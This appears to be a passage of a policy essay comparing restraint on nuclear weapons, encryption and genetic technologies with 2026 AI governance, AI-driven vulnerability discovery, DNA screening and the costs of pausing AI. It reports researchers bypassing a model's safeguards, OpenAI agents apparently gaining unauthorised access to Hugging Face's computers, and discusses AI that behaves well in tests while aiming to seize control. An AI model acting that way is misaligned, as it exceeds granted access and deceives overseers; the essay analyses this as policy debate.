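The following year, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California tried to find out how much of the bomb's design was still secret. It asked two young physicists, later joined by a third, to design a bomb using only published information. The National Security Archive (2025) has published declassified records of this project, the Nth Country Experiment. Managers communicated with the physicists only in writing, in case an expert's facial expression gave something away. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), the physicists could describe a test on paper, and anonymous bomb designers would calculate the result.

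They chose a plutonium bomb in which explosives squeeze the metal until a chain reaction starts. They knew a simpler uranium design would take less time but found this one more interesting. After about three years of part-time work, they handed in a design. A Livermore weapons expert told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb.

In the Nth Country Experiment, three capable physicists got a long way toward designing a nuclear bomb using a library, but nobody built it and we don't know whether it would have worked. Writers often cite the experiment as proof that knowledge is no obstacle to building a bomb, though Wellerstein (2012) disagrees in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*. Censors removed most of the laboratory's evaluation, but in the surviving parts the reviewers reported that their own calculations contradicted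 some of the physicists' figures, and they doubted the predicted power of the explosion.

It also shows that the material is much harder to get than the idea. The experiment's planners assumed that making the plutonium would require a 200-megawatt reactor and processing plants, which would cost about $60 million, or roughly $600 million today. Running them would take several hundred people and 100 tons of uranium a year. A reactor is also easier to detect because it is large and gives off heat, while three physicists working from library books are almost impossible to find.

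Building a nuclear weapon takes tacit knowledge, or practical skill, as well as the idea and the material. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that bomb-making depends so heavily on this skill that the world could partly lose the ability. If experienced designers retired without training successors, a later generation would have to reinvent much of their work, even with physics textbooks.

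The best evidence in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* comes from countries that had plans for the bomb. In 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Some of Europe's best physicists, working on Stalin's top priority, still needed four years to copy it. That was slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it, though much of the time went into producing plutonium in a country ruined by war.

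Michael Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* adds an example of failure that a shortage of material can't explain. When Livermore opened in 1952, its designers had all the secret documents from the older laboratory at Los Alamos. Their first two test bombs fizzled, and one didn't knock over the tower it stood on, though they were trying new designs, which made the task harder. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower and more expensive but probably doesn't stop it. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that somebody willing to take short cuts could make a crude bomb fairly quickly.

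The secret of how to build nuclear weapons leaked, and the need for skill only slowed people down, but governments could still control plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, inspectors count these materials and visit the plants that could produce them. Spies can often find secret plants too. South Africa's bomb programme was small and covert, but American intelligence followed it in reasonable detail.

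More than 80 years after the first test, nine countries have nuclear weapons. Maas reports that governments started or considered between 31 and 38 programmes and abandoned most of them. Inspections were only one reason. Sweden had reactors and good physicists but gave up its programme in the 1960s, partly because a bomb might have made the country a target. Other countries relied on American protection or gave in to American pressure.

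Matthew Barnett and colleagues are right that nobody prevented the invention of nuclear weapons. But if countries always pursued an overwhelming military advantage, far more than nine would have nuclear weapons by now. Kennedy's forecast of how many countries would get them was reasonable at the time, but it was far too high.

### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. By 1990 researchers had published strong methods, and any personal computer could run them. Banks, software companies and people who wanted privacy all had reasons to use encryption, but American intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages.

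The US government treated strong encryption as a munition, so a company needed a licence to export it. American firms sold web browsers with 128-bit keys at home and 40-bit keys abroad. A computer that tried a million keys a second could test all of the roughly 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys in 13 days, but it would never get through all the 128-bit keys. In 1995 a French researcher broke a message from the export version of the Netscape browser in eight days, mainly using idle time on about 120 workstations.

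The US government couldn't keep strong encryption inside the country. In 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, released a free encryption program called PGP, and copies soon appeared overseas. The Mechanize essay refers to the prosecution of developers, but in the best-known case, this one, prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and then dropped the matter without charging him. His supporters later printed the program's code as a book, because the export rules didn't cover books, and shipped it to Europe, where volunteers scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

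In 1993 the Clinton administration tried another approach, the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but let the government recover the key. Few people bought it, and the plan had failed by 1996. Most of the export limits on encryption ended in January 2000.

Matthew Barnett and colleagues write that these efforts collapsed within five years, which is true of the Clipper chip but not of the export limits. For much of the 1990s, those limits left ordinary foreign customers with browsers whose encryption a determined student could break, though people who cared enough could get something better. The limits held back the products of large companies, whose offices and bank accounts a court could reach, but did almost nothing to restrict the underlying knowledge.

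Weak encryption also outlasted the policy. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys and that attackers could trick browsers into using them.

### Genes, clones and embryos

People sometimes hold back from doing what they know how to do, as biologists did in the 1970s. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer worked out how to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Some colleagues worried that a gut bacterium given genes from a cancer virus might escape from the laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments.

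Researchers did so, as far as anyone knows. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules. A risky experiment might need a sealed laboratory or bacteria too weak to survive outside it, and a few experiments remained off limits. The US government issued its own rules the following year and relaxed them as no evidence of danger appeared. By 1978 scientists had made human insulin in bacteria.

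This pause held even though the technology depended on knowledge, but conditions were unusually favorable. Few laboratories could do the experiments, most relied on public grants, and a scientist who ignored the request would have lost the respect of the people who reviewed those grants. Nobody yet had a product to sell. The pause also lasted only seven months, and everyone could see how it might end. It is a better precedent for a short pause among a small group of experts than for an indefinite halt to a large industry, for which it is a weak one.

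Human cloning has gone unused for much longer. Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep in 1996, after 277 attempts, by putting the nucleus of an adult cell into an egg. Many countries then banned cloning human beings, and in 2005 the United Nations adopted a nonbinding declaration against it. Chinese researchers cloned monkeys in 2018, so the method can work in primates, but there has been no confirmed birth of a human clone.

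The Mechanize founders have a fair point about cloning. Few people want a clone enough to risk repeated miscarriages and a sick child, and infertile couples have better options. A dictator who cloned a great physicist would have to wait 25 years, and the clone might not become a good physicist. Governments give up almost nothing by forgoing cloning, so their restraint is weak evidence of how they would treat a technology they badly wanted.

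Embryo editing is a harder test, because some parents would want it. CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, made gene editing cheap enough for thousands of laboratories. A change made to an embryo passes to the resulting child's descendants, so biologists call this germline editing. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited, hoping to make the girls resistant to HIV. A third child followed. Other scientists condemned him almost at once, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

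Restraint failed once, since children have been born from edited embryos, but nobody is known to have repeated the experiment in the years that followed. Grace points out that countries mostly stayed away from human cloning and editing without a treaty, even though either might eventually have made them more competitive. A 2020 survey found that 75 countries prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos and none expressly allowed them. The bans are fairly easy to enforce, because a scientist needs a fertility clinic, a willing mother and doctors who could lose their licences. Many countries allow laboratory research on embryos that will never be implanted, so knowledge of the method keeps improving.

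The restraint on embryo editing was largely intact at the start of 2026 but under new pressure. Since 2015 the US Congress has used the annual budget to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials. But in the autumn of 2025 a San Francisco company called Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe enough to use. If it succeeds, demand for edited children could rise, which would test the ban in a way that the restraint on cloning was never tested.

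### The 18 days without Claude Fable 5

In a recent case from AI itself, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It was a public version of a model that Anthropic had previously shown to only a handful of organisations. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), it had safeguards to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about dangerous biology. Anthropic also launched the more powerful Mythos 5.

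Three days later, Anthropic received a US government order barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality on the spot. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the order.

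The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic later traced the order to researchers at Amazon, its main supplier of cloud computing. Newsday (2026) reported that they had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find flaws in software. Anthropic replied that the flaws in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic obviously wanted its product back on sale, but the government gave it no written evidence of anything worse.

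The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic agreed to in exchange:

- to look for security risks and deal with them without waiting for a complaint
- to work with the government on procedures for these models and future ones
- to report malicious activity to the government

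The department kept the right to bring the restrictions back. Mythos 5 returned only to American organisations that the government had approved.

The order shows that a government can take an advanced AI away from hundreds of millions of people within hours. It doesn't show that a government can stop AI development, because it concerned access to two finished models and set no limit on training. It may have slowed some research by shutting Anthropic's foreign staff out of the company's best tools, but any effect was small. Anthropic's *Newsroom* listed another new model, Claude Sonnet 5, beside the notice of Fable 5's return. The company has since released *Claude Fable 5.2*.

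A much longer ban on use might also have slowed development. AI Impacts found that countries which built fewer nuclear power stations also stopped learning how to build them cheaply, so the technology stagnated. Similarly, an AI company that couldn't sell its best model for two years would have less money to develop the next one. Eighteen days is too short to have that effect, and a company can keep using a model internally while customers wait.

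The Commerce Department also ran the encryption limits in their last years, using much the same legal tool. It worked in 2026 because Fable 5's weights were on servers that Anthropic controlled, and customers only sent questions to them. An order to Zimmermann could not affect the copies of his program on other people's computers. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the letter of 12 June would have come too late to keep them from spreading.

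Even a successful order of this kind works only for a short time. Open-weight models were about three months behind overall and six or seven months behind in cybersecurity, so anyone could have downloaded a model roughly equal to Fable 5 by the autumn, and one equal to it at hacking by around the end of the year. The order also gave other countries a reason to build their own models. Some European lawmakers called it a "kill switch" and argued that Europe needed AI that Washington couldn't turn off.

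### Knowledge, material, facilities and demand

In these cases, restraint lasted when it depended on something other than keeping people ignorant.

| Case | What control depended on | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Scarce material from large, visible plants | Nine countries have them |
| Encryption | Knowledge that anyone could copy | Most limits ended in 2000 |
| Recombinant DNA | A few laboratories with no product to lose | Seven-month pause, then safety rules |
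| Human cloning | Weak demand | No confirmed birth |
| Embryo editing | Clinics, licences and fairly weak demand | Three children, then no known repeat by the end of 2025 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Servers under one company's control | Public use stopped for 18 days; development continued |

AI falls on both sides of this line. Training a frontier model is more like making plutonium, because it takes scarce chips in buildings that are hard to hide. A published method or an open-weight model is more like PGP. Whether AI is "like nuclear weapons" or "like encryption" therefore depends on the stage being discussed. Advocates of a treaty mostly want to control training, and the nuclear record is somewhat encouraging for that goal. Keeping a released model away from criminals is closer to restricting the spread of PGP, which failed.

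The nuclear comparison still makes an AI treaty look more workable than it would be. Physics sets a rough minimum for the amount of plutonium in a bomb, and inspectors can rely on that minimum for decades. The compute needed for a given AI ability keeps falling, which Toner compares to a bomb that needs less and less uranium. A lasting treaty would therefore have to control knowledge after all.

AI models are also easier to copy than nuclear weapons, because a second bomb needs as much plutonium as the first, while a model can be copied for almost nothing.

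Tacit knowledge also offers less protection. Fuchs could give Moscow drawings, but not the skill of the people at Los Alamos. A file of model weights contains much of what its makers achieved, ready to run. Dennis describes a similar change in biology. At first, copying DNA with a method called PCR took a technician with "golden hands", and each laboratory had perhaps one. Then companies built machines to do it, and now anyone with a little training can use the method. Training a new frontier model still takes that kind of skill, but people can use an existing one without it.

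Chips also have more harmless uses than enriched uranium. AI Impacts notes that the construction of a nuclear power station is easy to notice, but a data centre training a dangerous AI may look just like one updating a search engine. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and an AI treaty with that many failures would have failed completely if one superintelligence were enough to cause a catastrophe.

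The biggest difference may be demand. Maas points out that restraint was easiest when a project was far from finished and had nothing useful to sell until then, when a single institution owned the work, or when the public hated the idea. AI has useful products at every stage and several competing owners. Public dislike might still grow, but no technology on the list of those refused was already earning as much money from as many customers as AI is.

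Grace answers that demand depends on what people believe they are buying. A company wants an AI that does as it is told. If it expected a system to escape and kill its owners, it would have no more use for that system than for a machine that only injured whoever switched it on. On this view, governments would no longer feel a temptation they had to resist.

That could happen, but it would take strong evidence that the technology endangers its owner. The bomb was dangerous mainly to other people, and governments wanted it for that reason. Many of the people building AI already say it might be as dangerous to them as to anyone else, yet they continue. An accident that changed their minds would probably do more to encourage restraint than any of the precedents.

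## Whether defences can keep pace with new capabilities

If demand for AI is too strong for governments to resist, much depends on whether defenders can prepare in time. The case for adaptation assumes they can. In 2026, AI models severely tested that assumption by starting to find weaknesses in software and encryption faster than people could fix them.

### The head start with Claude Mythos Preview

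By April 2026 Anthropic had trained Claude Mythos Preview, which was better than any earlier model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic withheld it from general sale and gave about 50 organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair flaws before criminals had a similar tool. Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026) names Amazon Web Services, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among these organisations. In June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations, most of which provide critical infrastructure.

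Finding software flaws turned out to be the easy part of defence. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the project's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version.

Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects, and the model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. People, mostly at outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that about 62 per cent were real and serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had repaired 75 of them.

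That number is low partly because maintainers normally get 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it. But several told Anthropic that they were overloaded, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. Companies repairing their own code did better, using a Claude model already on sale to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

The original partners' head start lasted between two and seven months. According to TechInformed, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, on 9 June, about two months after they got access. Criminals would have had to get around the safeguards to use it. Open-weight models were six or seven months behind in cybersecurity, so one as good as Mythos Preview was due in October or November. Organisations that joined in June had two months less than the original partners. Hospitals outside the programme had to rely on any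 suppliers that were in it.

### The PHP emergency

About 70 per cent of websites run on the programming language PHP. *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) describes how the security firm Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in early August to work out how an attacker could take control of computers that run PHP. A small group kept the method secret for about ten weeks while they prepared a fix, which changed some 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code.

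News of the flaws leaked just before the fix was ready. Their reference numbers appeared on internet forums, along with an exaggerated severity score. Calif then accidentally published a video of its demonstration, and another company released software that already contained the fix. On 21 October the PHP team issued emergency updates. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that these restrictions were precautions and don't show that anyone had hacked the sites.

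Five days later, SC Media UK reported successful attacks on a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but no mass exploitation. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had faced a real emergency or overreacted. Website owners may have installed the updates quickly enough, or the flaws may have been harder to use than people feared. We can't tell which, because so many owners took precautions.

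*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's view that AI found the flaws before attackers did. If so, defenders were ahead in this case. But *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a few maintainers had known of a bug since 2024. People had tolerated it until AI helped turn it into a working attack. Maintainers may have put aside many other old bugs because exploiting them looked too difficult.

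Website owners also could not install the repair during the ten weeks of secrecy, because nobody could send it to them without making it public. With software this widely used, installation starts when attackers already know there is a flaw and can study the repair too.

### Finding, fixing and installing

Defenders succeed if they can find a flaw, fix it and install the fix within the adaptation buffer, the time before attackers can easily get the same capability. The following example uses invented figures and concerns a flaw in the control software of a power grid. The grid's operators need four months to install any update because they have to test it and shut equipment down in turn.

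| Situation | Find (days) | Fix (days) | Install (days) | Total (days) | Buffer (days) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 90 | 30 | 120 | 240 | 270 | 30 days to spare |
| AI finds flaws ten times faster | 9 | 30 | 120 | 159 | 270 | 111 days to spare |
| The buffer also shrinks | 9 | 30 | 120 | 159 | 90 | 69 days late |
| Finding and fixing take no time | 0 | 0 | 120 | 120 | 90 | 30 days late |
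| Installation speeds up instead | 9 | 30 | 45 | 84 | 90 | 6 days to spare |

If the buffer is shorter than the time operators need to install updates, better AI for finding flaws can't protect those operators. They have to install updates faster, or somebody has to lengthen the buffer. With a buffer of six or seven months, about the current open-weight lag in cybersecurity, they would finish installing updates with three to eight weeks to spare.

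The table follows a single flaw, but the volunteers in Project Glasswing had a backlog. If AI finds 100 flaws a month in a project and its maintainers can repair 40, then 360 are waiting after six months, and the newest will wait another nine months. Faster discovery can therefore lengthen the average wait for a repair. Maintainers can repair the worst flaws first, but they still have to work out which those are.

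AI can also help fix software flaws. According to TechInformed, Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to write patches and check software before release. Anthropic reports that one security company's latest update contained over five times as many patches as usual. Getting patches installed is harder to speed up. Mythos Preview found a serious flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. The library's developers have fixed the flaw, but some of those devices will probably never receive the update.

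Meanwhile, the models keep improving. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's measurements of their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how many hours the task takes a skilled person. On METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Those of the best public models had reached up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

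At that rate, time horizons grow tenfold in a year and a hundredfold in two. An electricity company that takes two years to replace its control equipment would start when models can do about three days' work and finish when they can do more than a year's. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, and a longer time horizon doesn't translate directly into more damage. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time hardly changed, although the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

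Progress is also uneven. Models improve fastest where a computer can check the answer, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. A computer can check whether an attacker or defender has found a flaw, but defenders may also need to persuade a hospital to switch off a ward's computers for an evening. AI may speed up this slowest part of the defence least.

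### Weaknesses in encryption

Defenders could respond easily to the weakness found in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme (a mathematical method for proving who sent a message). HAWK was a candidate for a US standard that would resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, took 60 hours and about $100,000 to find a way to weaken it. HAWK would need keys twice as long to give the same protection, which removed much of its appeal.

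Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the weakness in June and published the result on 28 July, and the designers withdrew the scheme. HAWK was not yet in use, so no one had to replace it. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas, one of the designers, said that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. A human researcher reached similar results later the same week.

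Even here, checking the result took longer than finding it. Mythos Preview took a week to improve an attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to be confident it was right.

Encryption already in use is a harder problem. On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. But the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government communications, urged operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

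The government had also tried to slow the research. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relays a New York Times report that the NSA asked both companies to pause and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, writes that it was unclear whether every laboratory had complied. The laboratories had not broken the encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

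In a joint statement published on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, don't affect the new US post-quantum standards and aren't an immediate threat to the public (Anthropic, 2026). The statement did not announce a pause, but the companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. They are also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

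Both companies now plan to move their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. They have excellent engineers and knew about the problem before almost anyone else, yet they need months. A small bank or a local council will presumably need much longer. Changing the encryption also can't protect messages that somebody has already recorded and may later be able to read.

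The statement cites Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for her work on cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, because defenders need time to respond, but opposes slowing the research itself. People trust an encryption method because experts have tried for decades to break it, and Goldwasser doubts that a few laboratories or one country can keep a mathematical discovery to themselves. A human nearly matched Claude on HAWK, which is a small piece of evidence for her view.

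The officials' fear of theft is also reasonable, and a hypothetical timetable helps to compare the two concerns. Suppose an adversary would discover a weakness without help in 24 months, and defenders need 18 months to replace the encryption once they know about it.

| What happens | Time exposed |
|---|---|
| Laboratories find it now and keep the details secret | None; defenders finish six months early |
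| Laboratories find it now and spies steal it after six months | 12 months |
| Laboratories don't look, and defenders learn of it only when the adversary does | 18 months |

On these figures, the research helps even if spies steal it. But if defenders were already replacing their encryption because of quantum computers and would have finished within 24 months, the theft would expose them for up to a year in which they would otherwise have been safe. Most organisations were probably not that far along, since even Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several years. Goldwasser has the better argument here, provided that the laboratories guard their results well and defenders act on the warning.

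### Biology and DNA screening

Software developers can at least send a repair over the internet. Defenders against a new disease have to manufacture vaccines, tests and masks and get them to people. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020, so an AI that designed it instantly would have saved only a few days. American regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later, after trials and while factories were still increasing production. By the end of 2021, fewer than one person in ten in the poorest countries had received a dose of any Covid-19 vaccine.

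Delays of that length strengthen the case for keeping dangerous material away from attackers. Many companies that make DNA to order check each order against a database of dangerous sequences and verify the customer's identity. In the United States this screening is largely voluntary. A 2024 federal framework required government-funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline.

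Tests of screening have given mixed results. In 2024 Rey Edison and colleagues at MIT reported that, with the FBI's knowledge, they had placed disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, and that 36 had filled them. Someone with the pieces would still need considerable laboratory skill to make a virus.

Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues described a more encouraging case in the journal Science in October 2025. They used AI to redesign dangerous proteins and found that screening programs missed many of the new versions. They privately warned the programs' makers before publishing, and the updated programs caught about 97 per cent of the designs that seemed most likely to work. Since nobody made the proteins, the researchers couldn't say how many of the remaining designs would have been harmful.

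The update was quick because it involved only a few programs and their makers. But an attacker needs just one supplier that doesn't screen, so better software is not enough without rules that cover every supplier. The other defences take longer. Buterin's plan for cleaner indoor air, for example, would require equipment in millions of buildings, and installation would have to be well advanced before an outbreak began.

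### Failures that nobody can learn from

People have improved most of these defences by learning from mistakes. The security firms that mishandled the PHP disclosure, for example, can be more careful next time. In a 2002 paper on threats to human survival, Nick Bostrom argued that our approach to such threats "cannot be one of trial-and-error", because nobody would be left to learn from the error. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the same reasoning to AI in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, arguing that researchers won't get a second attempt if they fail the first time they try to control an AI powerful enough to kill everyone.

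The main objection to relying on adaptation is that some failures may be impossible to recover from. A hospital that suffers a serious break-in once every fifty years, a 2 per cent chance each year, can restore its records and carry on. If each new generation of AI had the same chance of permanently escaping human control, the chance of getting safely through 20 generations would be about 67 per cent. Defenders could reduce the risk by studying smaller accidents, but they would have no chance to apply the lessons of a permanent loss of control.

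In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the first serious failure would be impossible to recover from. They argue that an AI needs power as well as intelligence to cause a catastrophe, and that people decide how much power to give it. A company would not let an AI run a factory until it had proved reliable in less important jobs, and an AI that followed its instructions to absurd lengths would fail in those jobs first. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, which would leave time to notice problems. They treat an AI that only pretends to behave well as an engineering problem that developers can work on by testing and monitoring their systems.

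They also think nobody can estimate the probability of such a catastrophe well enough to base policy on it, whereas resilience is useful whichever forecast is right.

Their argument gives good reason to expect small failures before large ones. The July break-in at Hugging Face was one, and AI companies responded to it. But the break-in also weakens their claim that people decide how much power an AI has, because OpenAI's agents gained access to Hugging Face's computers without anyone granting it.

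Good behaviour in small jobs is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because an AI that meant to take control later would have good reason to do those jobs well. A good record would be reassuring only if the AI could not tell which jobs were tests, or if developers could check its aims in some other way.

The objection counts heavily against adaptation only if loss of control is reasonably likely, because people can imagine an irreversible disaster from almost any powerful technology. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the available probabilities are unreliable, but that doesn't make the risk small. The objection also doesn't justify neglecting hospital computers or DNA screening, since people would need both even if AI development were halted.

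For loss of control, the objection seems stronger than the reply. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument holds only if small failures come first and people learn from them before the models become much more capable. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. By early December, companies had agreed to outside evaluators and a voluntary accord, and Anthropic had agreed to its 14-day wait. At the rate METR measured, time horizons would have more than doubled in those four and a half months.

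## What enforcement would cost and what delay would buy

A pause could give safety researchers and defenders more time, but governments would have to enforce it, and everyone would wait longer for the benefits of better models. Some people who think a halt is possible still oppose it because they fear that enforcement would be worse than the danger, or that the extra time would achieve little.

### The surveillance objection

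In *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*, Constantin (2026) reported that Max Hodak answered the proposal by saying that a ban on training would need "an exhaustive surveillance state". *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), from the Internet Governance Project, predicts that large countries would break a pause, and that an effective pause would mean surveillance and control of computing worldwide.

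In 2023 Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, argued that any country that broke an indefinite pause might become enormously rich. He pointed out that governments haven't managed to get rid of tax havens, which gain far less than a country with human-level AI would. Training would also get cheaper. Using Carlsmith's middle estimate of the brain's computation, Barnett calculated that a human-level AI might eventually take only 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which cost about $1 million in 2023. Even if a treaty made chips about ten times as expensive, a decade of ordinary hardware progress might bring the price back down.

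An authority would therefore have to watch more and more people. Barnett concluded, with some uncertainty, that only a global police state could make a pause last more than a few decades. He thought even a police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but he didn't think anyone had shown that one was imminent.

David Manheim, who took part in the same debate, answered that people had made similar predictions about nuclear controls, which mostly contained the bomb without creating a world police state. Inspectors count plutonium and enriched uranium, and they don't have to follow every physicist. The blogger Scott Alexander thought that treaties usually fail because countries don't sign them or don't keep them. He expected voters who supported a ban on giant training runs to turn against it once it interfered with their laptops. If he is right, a ban might not last long,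 but it would probably collapse before it became a tyranny.

The nuclear example is good evidence about a pause that depends on rare equipment, but Barnett's argument is about a later time, when the equipment is no longer rare.

### From data centres to home computers

Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, and a developer is willing to spend four months on the training run. As training methods improve, inspectors have to look for smaller and smaller groups of chips. The dates in the table assume that the compute needed to train the model falls by a factor of three to ten each year.

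| Compute needed | Hardware for a four-month run | When | What inspectors would have to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 10,000 H100s | Now | Large data centres |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 100 H100s | In 2 to 4 years | Server rooms in companies, universities and hospitals |
| 10²² FLOP | One H100 | In 4 to 8 years | Every sale and rental of an AI chip |
| 10²¹ FLOP | One gaming card | In 5 to 10 years | Home computers |

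An H100 and its share of the server use about as much electricity as an average American home, so 10,000 of them use as much as a small town. Inspectors could find such a site from power and sales records, and the owner would usually be a large company worried about its trade secrets. But a hundred chips fit in one room. To check sites that small, inspectors would have to enter hospitals and universities that have no interest in building dangerous AI, and might see patients' records.

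By the last stage, the authorities would need to know what programs people run at home. Nick Bostrom imagined how a government might prevent mass destruction if the means of causing it were easy to obtain. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and officers would watch anyone whose behaviour a computer flagged as suspicious.

Hodak's description therefore greatly exaggerates what Hendrycks's pause would need at first. It is more accurate for the draft treaty, which would already cover any cluster of more than 16 H100s. Hodak would probably be right if governments maintained either rule for thirty years while methods kept improving.

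Governments could make enforcement less intrusive by controlling what manufacturers sell instead of what people have at home. If manufacturers stopped selling the most powerful gaming cards, some gamers and scientists would be annoyed, but nobody would have to inspect their computers. The cards already sold would still be a problem.

### Limits on researchers

Restricting research on training methods would also delay the later stages, but the burden would fall on researchers. Suppose a graduate student finds a way to train a model that reads medical scans with a tenth of the usual compute. If the method also works for general-purpose models, rules like those in the draft treaty might forbid her to publish it, which would keep it from hospitals too. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who argued against a pause in 2023, expected the same problem to affect safety research. Work that helps people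 understand a model can also help them improve it, so officials would want to approve it first, which would slow it down.

Matthew Barnett thought that halting progress in methods would require police to suppress what people ordinarily consider free speech. But Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, expected methods to improve much more slowly during a long pause even without a ban on research, because money and talented people would move to other industries.

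The evidence that many improvements help only in large training runs supports Heninger. For a pause of a few years, governments could probably leave publication alone and accept that the pause might not last as long. That seems better than policing scientific papers, which would be expensive, unpopular and easy to evade. But leaving publication alone might not be enough for a pause of several decades.

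### The benefits people would go without

*AI risks are not fundamentally unique* compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880. The comparison rests on simple growth models, which predict that AI able to replace human labour would make economies grow at least ten times as fast. An economy that grows 2 per cent a year is 22 per cent larger after a decade, while one that grows 20 per cent a year is more than six times as large.

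The most serious loss from delay would probably be in medicine. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 6 million more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points, or about one chance in 1,300. If AI would prevent every death, the threshold would be 0.75 percentage points.

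Those are low thresholds for a short pause. On the higher figure, a thirty-year pause would have to reduce the risk by more than 22 percentage points, and many people don't think the total risk is that large.

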